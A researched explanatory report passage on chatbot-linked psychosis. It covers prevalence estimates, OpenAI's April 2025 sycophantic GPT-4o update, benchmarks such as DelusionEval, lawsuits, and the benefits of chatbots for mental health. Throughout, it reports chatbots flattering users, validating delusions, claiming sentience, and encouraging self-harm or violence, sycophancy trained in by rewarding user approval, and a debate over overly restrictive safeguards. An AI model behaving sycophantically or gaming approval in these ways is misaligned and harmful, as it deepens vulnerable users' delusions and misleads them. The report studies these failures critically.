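| Buck and Maheux | Young AI users who agreed with a delusion-like statement | 241 at elevated risk; 605 at low risk | One survey | 13.3–30.7%; 2.8–14.7% |

Three of these rates are almost the same, but this is a coincidence because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users who might be psychotic or manic, for any reason, during one week. Anthropic counted conversations that might mislead someone. The Danish researchers counted patients with a documented problem, not necessarily psychosis (it could be an eating disorder, for example), over almost three years.

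Bergson and colleagues make a similar comparison, writing that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But 0.013% is close only to the figure for messages. Because it is a share of patients, the figure for users is a more natural comparison, and that figure is about five times as high.

If both studies had detected the same thing equally well, the rate at Vanderbilt should have been far higher than OpenAI's. People receiving mental-health care are much more prone to psychosis than the average ChatGPT user, and the Vanderbilt records covered more than three years, while OpenAI's data covered a week.

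The paper is also inconsistent about who the 215,712 patients were. The results section describes them as people receiving mental-health care, but the discussion section treats the 0.013% as a rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis. The first description must be right. *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues*, a review of 73 articles, found a median prevalence of 4.6 per 1,000 people. At that rate, a population would need about 47 million people, compared with Tennessee's seven million or so, to include 215,712 with psychotic disorders.

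This makes AI psychosis look more common among people with psychosis. If one in 20 of Vanderbilt's mental-health patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients with psychosis, 20 times the published rate. The one-in-20 figure is hypothetical, but any realistic share would raise the rate considerably.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Hospital notes miss most chatbot use because clinicians mostly don't ask about it or don't write down the answer. Bergson and colleagues found only 17 patients with psychosis and a record of harmless chatbot use, in a period when hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots. In Denmark, the search terms appeared in the notes of 0.2% of patients, whereas 89% of the young Americans in Buck and Maheux's survey had used generative AI. The survey recruited people online, who probably use more AI than most, but that can't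 explain such a large gap.

A psychiatrist is more likely to write down that a patient believes ChatGPT sends them secret messages than that the patient uses it for cooking, so the notes probably overrepresent harmful use, though it is unclear by how much. If Vanderbilt's notes captured one case in ten, the true number would be 280, or 0.13% of patients, and if they captured one in 100, it would be 1.3%. Neither study could count people who never saw a psychiatrist.

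Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks it found only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the rise in recorded cases came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots, according to Aarhus University. Greater awareness helps clinicians miss fewer cases, but it could also lead them to blame a chatbot that a patient merely happened to use. Even researchers sometimes disagree about how to classify cases. The raters at Vanderbilt agreed on 86% of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest.

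When automated classifiers look for something rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases they find. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this to medical testing. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test detects 99% of the sick while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the healthy. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 sick people and wrongly flag about 1,000 healthy ones, so fewer than one in ten positive results would be right.

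OpenAI gives no error rate with its 0.07% estimate, and even a low rate of false positives would inflate it substantially. Wrongly flagging three in every 10,000 healthy users would account for over 40% of the estimate, and wrongly flagging seven would account for all of it. The true number could also be higher, because a classifier can't detect a delusion that a user never mentions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

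### How much psychosis would there be anyway?

Psychosis was fairly common long before chatbots. At the median rate of 4.6 per 1,000, about 3.7 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have a psychotic disorder. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is only 15% of that. The comparison is rough because people with a psychotic disorder don't have symptoms all the time, some won't reveal them to a chatbot, and OpenAI also counted mania. Even so, ordinary illness among users could easily account for all 560,000. ChatGPT may have harmed some of them, but the 0.07% figure isn't evidence that it did.

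The same problem affects stories about people who had no psychiatric history, began talking to a chatbot and then became psychotic. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* collects estimates of how many people newly develop any psychotic disorder each year. They range from 15.8 per 100,000 in São Paulo, Brazil, to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India. At those rates, 800 million users would have about 126,000 to 367,000 new cases a year, so many first episodes will begin during a period of chatbot use by coincidence.

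The patients at Vanderbilt also resemble people who develop psychosis without using chatbots. Their median age was 27.5, and two thirds were men. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* summarizes a study in Montreal from 2004 to 2006, long before ChatGPT, which found 82.9 new cases of psychotic disorders a year per 100,000 men aged 14 to 25 and 32.2 per 100,000 women of the same age.

### Separating cause from coincidence

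When a heavy chatbot user becomes psychotic, the chatbot may have contributed, but the illness may have come first, or something else may have caused both. People in the early stages of psychosis often sleep badly, withdraw from others and become absorbed in strange ideas, all of which could lead to long nights with a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. In that case the chatbot would have worsened the illness but not started it.

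Published cases often have several possible causes. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her she wasn't crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode to a substance.

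The chat logs in such cases are fairly good evidence that a chatbot made things worse for someone. In them, the chatbot agrees with a delusion that a relative or a doctor would have challenged. But the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

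Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. More than half of the study period came after that release, so about 16 cases would have fallen there at a constant rate. Growth in chatbot use and greater awareness among staff could explain the other eight. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation.

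Researchers could get better evidence by recruiting people before they become ill, recording their symptoms and chatbot use over several years, and checking which increases first. If heavy use predicted later psychosis among people with the same initial symptoms, sleep and drug use, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation. Researchers could also use chat logs to help determine whether a delusion began with the user or the chatbot.

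A randomized trial would provide stronger evidence still. Assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that might harm them would be unethical, but researchers could ask half of a group of heavy users to cut down, or give half of them a less sycophantic model. If delusions then eased more in that half, the chatbot had probably been making them worse. Companies also run something close to an experiment whenever they replace a model for some users before others. Linking those changes to health records could reveal an effect, if the companies shared the data and privacy law allowed it.

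### Has psychosis become more common?

If chatbots were causing psychosis on a very large scale, new diagnoses or hospital admissions should have risen, but there seem to be no published figures that could show this yet. The most relevant recent study covers 12.2 million people in Ontario. According to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026), yearly new cases there rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, but were stable or fell among people aged 21 to 50.

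A headline about that 60% could easily mislead readers who have heard about AI psychosis. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so it could have affected only about the last year of the 26-year period. The study's lead author, Daniel Myran, named substance use as a leading possible explanation, according to Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026). In *Psychosis soars in younger generations*, he adds that better care and earlier diagnosis may explain some of the increase.

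Diagnoses have risen before, too. *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors* followed two groups of people from northern Finland to the age of 27. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis in 1.01% of those born in 1966 and 1.90% of those born in 1986. The younger group turned 27 in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT. An increase since 2022 would therefore prove little about chatbots unless researchers compared it with the existing trend.

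In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) found that common mental health conditions have increased substantially, particularly among children and young people. These are conditions such as anxiety and depression, so the finding isn't evidence that psychosis has increased.

### Is it "mass psychosis"?

The best argument for the phrase is that chatbots have so many users. Hospital notes also clearly miss cases, and milder effects are much more common than severe ones. Anthropic found mild potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 60 conversations. Among conversations that people chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, though the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

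But mild distortion is very different from psychosis. Someone who overrates a business plan because a chatbot flattered them has a less accurate belief but can still tell what is real. Widespread small errors of this sort are more plausible than mass psychosis and could be a serious social problem, but calling them psychosis confuses two different harms.

Psychosis on the scale that "mass" implies is hard to reconcile with what clinicians have seen. If 1% of a billion users had a first psychotic episode in a single year, that would be ten million people, roughly 20 to 60 times the usual number of new cases in a population that size. Psychiatric wards would overflow. Vanderbilt's clinicians noticed a much smaller problem. One psychologist there reported seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health.

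Patients don't seem to share the same delusions, either. One believes that a dead relative is speaking, another that a romantic interest is sending spiritual messages, and another that he has invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Some themes recur, such as having a special mission, but these were already common in psychosis before chatbots.

National statistics could rule out mass psychosis fairly easily, but they could miss a smaller effect that still matters a great deal. If chatbots raised the number of new psychotic illnesses among ChatGPT's weekly users by 5%, about 6,000 to 18,000 more people would become ill each year, based on the incidence rates from Brazil and India. That doesn't count anyone whose existing illness got worse. Among Ontario's teenagers, a 5% increase would be very hard to see because it would equal less than three years of a trend that began long before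 chatbots.

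## Why did release checks miss this harm, and have later models fixed it?

OpenAI's checks missed the harm because none of them measured it, and the company overruled the few testers who noticed something wrong. Its newer models confirm delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. But they still get worse as conversations grow longer, and some other companies' models have improved much less.

### The update of April 2025

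On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

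OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which no test tracked |
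| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

The safety tests were mostly designed around users who want to hurt somebody else, but a sycophantic model harms the user. The user trial had a worse flaw because it measured approval, which sycophancy tends to win, so a more sycophantic model could score higher.

The remaining check was the expert testers, whose list of things to look for did not include sycophancy. Some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

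### Why training on approval produces agreement

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May explains how that feedback entered the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so a model can raise its score without giving better answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as exploiting quirks in the people who rate the model.

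An invented example shows how small changes in the weight given to users' ratings could change which answer training favors. A user asks whether to quit a job to work on a doubtful invention. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and an enthusiastic one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, but if they make up half, the enthusiastic answer does, 0.75 to 0.65. The enthusiastic answer scores higher whenever the ratings count for more than a third.

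OpenAI thinks something like this happened. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Long conversations can make the problem worse. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if it has already agreed many times that the user has made a great discovery, it will most naturally agree again. This encourages the user to bring a bolder version of the idea. ChatGPT's memory feature can carry some of this into later conversations. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

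### What the chat logs show

The April update was public for less than a week, so it can explain only a small part of the harm. OpenAI then went back to an earlier GPT-4o, which also had problems.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. Many came from a support group. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. GPT-4o was the model in 81% of the chats. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

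The researchers defined 28 behaviors and had a Google model label every message. In a sample of 560 labels, 78% matched the majority view of human raters. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (more than 80% elsewhere in the paper). They attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

The logs also fit the idea that user and chatbot reinforce each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, because users who were already attached to the chatbot would probably express more romantic interest and also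 talk for longer.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. It did worse with 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%. Even at the lower figure, the chatbot encouraged violence about as often as it discouraged it.

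The study had no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter millions of other people just as often without making them delusional, so we can't tell from the logs how dangerous a given amount of sycophancy is. But the logs show a kind of failure that a test of single replies would easily miss, because one flattering message looks harmless.

### OpenAI's reported improvement

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release. But when it released a new version of GPT-5 on 15 August 2025, it still had no release test for how the model responds to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. When OpenAI later built one, only 27.3% of the August model's answers passed, compared with 92.6% for an update released on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August model had scored 87.4% on an existing test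 about suicidal intent, so doing well on one kind of crisis did not mean it would do well on the other.

OpenAI estimated that the October update reduced undesired responses by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. It compared the update with the August version of GPT-5 and used its own definitions of good behavior.

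Clinicians recruited by OpenAI found a smaller improvement. They rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The smallest reduction, 39%, was in the category that includes psychosis. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on who is judging.

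These figures can't be compared directly, since the baselines and the conversations differ. I give more weight to the clinicians' assessments, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good answer in its own measurements.

### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies on 589 excerpts from real conversations, mostly about 20 messages long. The excerpts came from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The tested model wrote a reply to each user message. The researchers then returned to the original conversation for the next test, so a model's own replies never affected what came later. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether each reply showed one of 16 behaviors.

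GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behavior in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same excerpts. This score combines four behaviors: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the model lacks, and bringing up metaphysical themes such as awakening. Most of GPT-5.4's 15.6% comes from the metaphysical themes. Outright endorsement of delusions, probably the most dangerous of the four, almost disappeared:

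| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

The two columns use different excerpts. The second uses conversations in which the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, and a high score is good.

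Progress was uneven. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower overall delusion score than the full GPT-5.4 (11.2%). Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection for the user or a special bond with them about twice as often as the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference.

GPT-5.4 also got worse with more context. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the score covers every reply in an excerpt, including replies after the conversation has moved on, but this is less likely to explain the increase.

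Moore and colleagues found that every 100 additional messages raised delusion-linked behavior by about four percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about four, even after they accounted for how often earlier chatbot replies in the conversation had shown the same behavior. Longer conversations therefore seem to make models worse even without any tendency to copy those replies.

The test has serious limits. All its material comes from 18 people, and the self-harm excerpts come from only six. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so the percentages don't measure how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use. The judge was an OpenAI model that graded OpenAI's models, among others, and it agreed with human raters about 80% of the time. OpenAI and Google also helped fund the work.

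The test may also be too lenient. GPT-4o scored 50.3% when rerun, but the chatbots' original replies in the same excerpts, most of them known to be GPT-4o's, scored 86.2%. Some of that gap is inevitable, because the researchers picked excerpts where the original chatbot behaved badly. But the rerun also lacked ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which may have made the real product behave worse.

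### Does recognizing a delusion protect the user?

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same problem over a simulated month. Each model received an identical script of 30 daily messages from a user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated each answer.

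GPT-4o first treated the user's experiences as a possible mental-health problem on day 22. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but neither version advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. They kept offering comfort and help themselves, which is questionable when the chatbot has become part of the delusion. The three Claude 4.5 models reacted between days 3 and 6 and recommended stepping away on most days after that. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognized the problem.

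Each model went through the script only once, so a second run might give different dates. The fixed script also couldn't show whether a user would have taken the advice.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests some newer models for flattery, deference, false intimacy and similar behavior. It uses 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations, that had provoked such behavior in at least one older model. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, down from 67.3% for Grok 3, released 19 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate. Anthropic's largest models barely improved between February and September, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and the Chinese open-weight models stayed at around 60%.

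Grok's improvement suggests that a developer can reduce these behaviors quickly. But the test did not measure delusions, and a model that flatters less in its first reply could still give in to the user after 300 messages. Huang and colleagues also tested conversations of two to five turns, and violation rates rose even over those few turns.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

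The plaintiffs in the original 12 cases allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an organization on the plaintiffs' side, ties the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*.

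Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, announcing separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping users plan violence. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 also describes a model that was too agreeable, but presents this as an accident of training, so the two sides will probably dispute what the company intended.

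OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Protections for teenagers would not have covered many of the documented cases of delusion, because many of the Vanderbilt patients were adults, and the few participants in the chat-log study who gave their age were between 30 and 55.

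OpenAI has also failed to stop a suit over a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his beliefs about her, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. A court can let a case proceed, or coordinate a group of cases, without finding that ChatGPT caused the deaths. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. A trial in any of these cases could reveal complete chat logs and internal test results that researchers have not seen.

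### What would a stricter test have needed?

Release testers have to look for the behavior that leads to harm, because the harm itself is too rare to appear in time. At the invented rate used earlier, one severe episode a year per 100,000 users, a week-long trial with 100,000 people would produce about 0.02 episodes on average, so a larger user trial would not have caught the problem.

The test would also have needed long conversations with users who are becoming unwell. Such a test is cheap to run. Moore and colleagues estimate that running DelusionEval on GPT-4o cost about $100, including the judge, although adding hundreds of earlier messages costs more. Suitable conversations are harder to get, and researchers began collecting these chat logs only in September 2025, after people had been harmed. OpenAI was better placed because it had its own users' conversations and had been discussing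 sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update.

A bad test result must also be able to stop a release. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight than testers' doubts, and nobody had decided beforehand how bad a result would have to be to block the update. One simple rule is that a new model may not do worse than the one it replaces. GPT-4o would have failed that rule on endorsing delusions, scoring 36.7% against GPT-4 Turbo's 18.5%. The rule would have to cover every update, however minor, since OpenAI had expected the April change to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance.

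A test that only penalized agreement would give good scores to models that fail in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions but also almost never discouraged self-harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the simulated user to stop chatting and seek professional help on day 3, when he had described only mild, odd experiences, and Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure too. The test would therefore also need to include healthy people with unusual beliefs and penalize models that treat them as patients.

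## When is a rare failure an acceptable price for a useful product?

A rare failure in a useful product is acceptable when failures are independent, limited in size, and noticed in time to correct, and when the people they harm chose the risk and share the benefit. Harm from chatbots only partly meets these conditions, and human extinction meets none of them.

### The argument for accepting failures

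On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could relax most of the restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Verified adults would also get erotica, under the principle "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). When people objected, Altman answered that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

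Suppose a chatbot with a billion users triggers 10,000 delusional episodes a year, as in the earlier example, but also relieves one user in 1,000 of depression that would otherwise have gone untreated. That is a million people helped, or 100 for every person harmed. A restriction that prevented half of the episodes but drove away a tenth of the people helped would spare 5,000 people and leave 100,000 depressed. Regulators could easily make this mistake, because harm caused by a chatbot leads to news coverage and lawsuits, while depression that persists because a chatbot became less useful does not.

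Heavy regulation can also push people towards less careful products. Alison Darcy's company built Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, and ran it with a safety committee, an outside physician and formal procedures for reporting harm. She writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that more than 1.5 million people used it with no serious adverse events detected. But she argues that companies may prefer to act as if they were unregulated when doing the right thing is "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow". In the same collection, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues that regulating AI as a single category makes no more sense than regulating "drugs" as one, because the benefits outweigh the risks in some tasks but not others.

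Woebot's monitors saw no serious events among 1.5 million people. If they would have caught every such event, the true rate is unlikely to be above about one in 500,000. However, Woebot mostly used replies that people had written in advance, so its record is weak evidence about chatbots that write their own.

### Do chatbots improve mental health?

The invented example assumed a large benefit, and the best single trial supports that assumption. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to wait. After four weeks, depression symptoms among the depressed users had fallen by 51% on average, much more than in the waiting group. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped run the trial, recommends that trained staff review conversations during such trials and step in if necessary, a safeguard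 that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.

Results are less impressive when many trials are combined, as in the four meta-analyses in the table. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes one on generative AI. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a common talking treatment. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reports an analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 people.

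| Meta-analysis | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, summarized by Yesil | −0.21 | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| CBT chatbots | −0.40 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| University students, compared with little or no treatment | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| The 18 studies | −0.26 | −0.19 |

These numbers are the differences in symptoms between the average chatbot user and the average person in the comparison group, in standard deviations. A negative number means the chatbot users had fewer symptoms. At −0.21, the average chatbot user has fewer symptoms than about 58% of the comparison group, and at −0.41, fewer than about 66%. If the chatbot had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

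Even these effects may be overstated. Of the 20 trials in the analysis that Yesil summarizes, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. A more cautious statistical method could not rule out that there was no effect on depression. Few trials followed people for more than three months.

Results also depend heavily on the comparison group. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and almost any attention may help. Among the students, chatbots had no reliable advantage over another conversational program, although only two comparisons tested this. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires, but the therapy chatbot did not do significantly better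 than ChatGPT. If the result holds in a larger trial, it would strengthen the case for general-purpose chatbots.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave some of 540 anxious or depressed adults a generative AI app and the rest standard CBT materials. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the materials, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The app caused no increase in adverse events. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, which sells such software.

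Trials among people who were not seeking treatment have had mixed results. In one, 486 students at three US institutions either got a well-being app called Flourish or joined a waiting list for six weeks (Marginal Revolution, *An RCT on AI and mental health*, 2025). Many users described feeling better, but the paper on the trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), acknowledges that general engagement may explain some of the effects. In another, 400 pregnant women and new parents from minority groups got either a maternal-health chatbot or monthly children's books. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that after a year, the groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points out of 21 and their depression scores by 0.23 out of 27, and that neither difference was significant.

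### Comfort now, loneliness later

Chatbots are good at making people feel better during a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to a companion app eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Longer trials have had less favorable results.

The largest study is French. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked people to have at least one personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the study had 12,365 participants, enough to detect small effects. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more depressive feelings, and ate dinner alone more often.

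But Fréget and colleagues assigned people to these conversations, and choice seems to matter. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three studies with 1,951 people. In two of them, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then chatted for five minutes with a partner assigned at random. Only those who had wanted an AI rated its support as better than a human's. The French experiment may therefore overstate the harm to people who seek out a chatbot, and studies that let everyone choose may overstate the benefit to people who turn to one because nobody else is available.

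For lonely people, another person may be a better remedy. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial in which only students who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined, but the decline may have had other causes. A chatbot could still be the best available option for somebody who has no one to text.

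### Health advice

Doctors would worry most about bad medical advice, and some older models gave a lot of it. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study, published in February 2026, in which 16 physicians rated 888 answers to realistic patient questions. The physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's.

A controlled trial with 1,298 people in the UK tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Participants who used a chatbot did no better than those who used traditional methods, according to the University of Oxford. The models did well when researchers tested them alone, so the way people and chatbots exchanged information caused much of the problem. Newer models may have fixed some of this by asking better questions.

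Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships or, in the control group, hobbies. Two or three weeks later, 75% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

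The researchers filtered the replies and later found that 0.09% of them were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. If 100 million people each had one such conversation without a filter, about a million would see a potentially harmful reply at that rate.

These trials suggest that chatbots relieve depression modestly compared with no treatment, but have no proven advantage over other sources of support. Most of the trials tested models that are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better. A defender of chatbots can also reply that their main benefits lie in work, learning and science, and that emotional support makes up only about 3% of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Shi and colleagues take that figure from industry reports.

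That reply is correct, but it concerns the total benefit of chatbots, and a decision about a safeguard should count only the benefit that the safeguard would take away. Training a chatbot to stop endorsing delusions need not make it worse at writing code. Suppose such a safeguard prevents 5,000 psychotic episodes a year and costs each of a billion users 50 cents' worth of enjoyment. The total cost is $500 million, or $100,000 per episode prevented, which seems a fair price. If each user lost $20 worth of enjoyment, the cost would be $4 million per episode, and Altman's complaint would be much harder to dismiss.

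### The antidepressant warnings

Safety rules can do more harm than the danger they address, and opponents of strict rules can point to US warnings about antidepressants as a possible example. In 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered its most prominent type of warning for these drugs, after pooling 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The agency extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

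Lu and colleagues (2014) reported in the *BMJ* that antidepressant use among adolescents in 11 US health plans then fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a measure of suicide attempts, rose by 21.7%, or about two per 100,000 adolescents. Deaths by suicide did not change.

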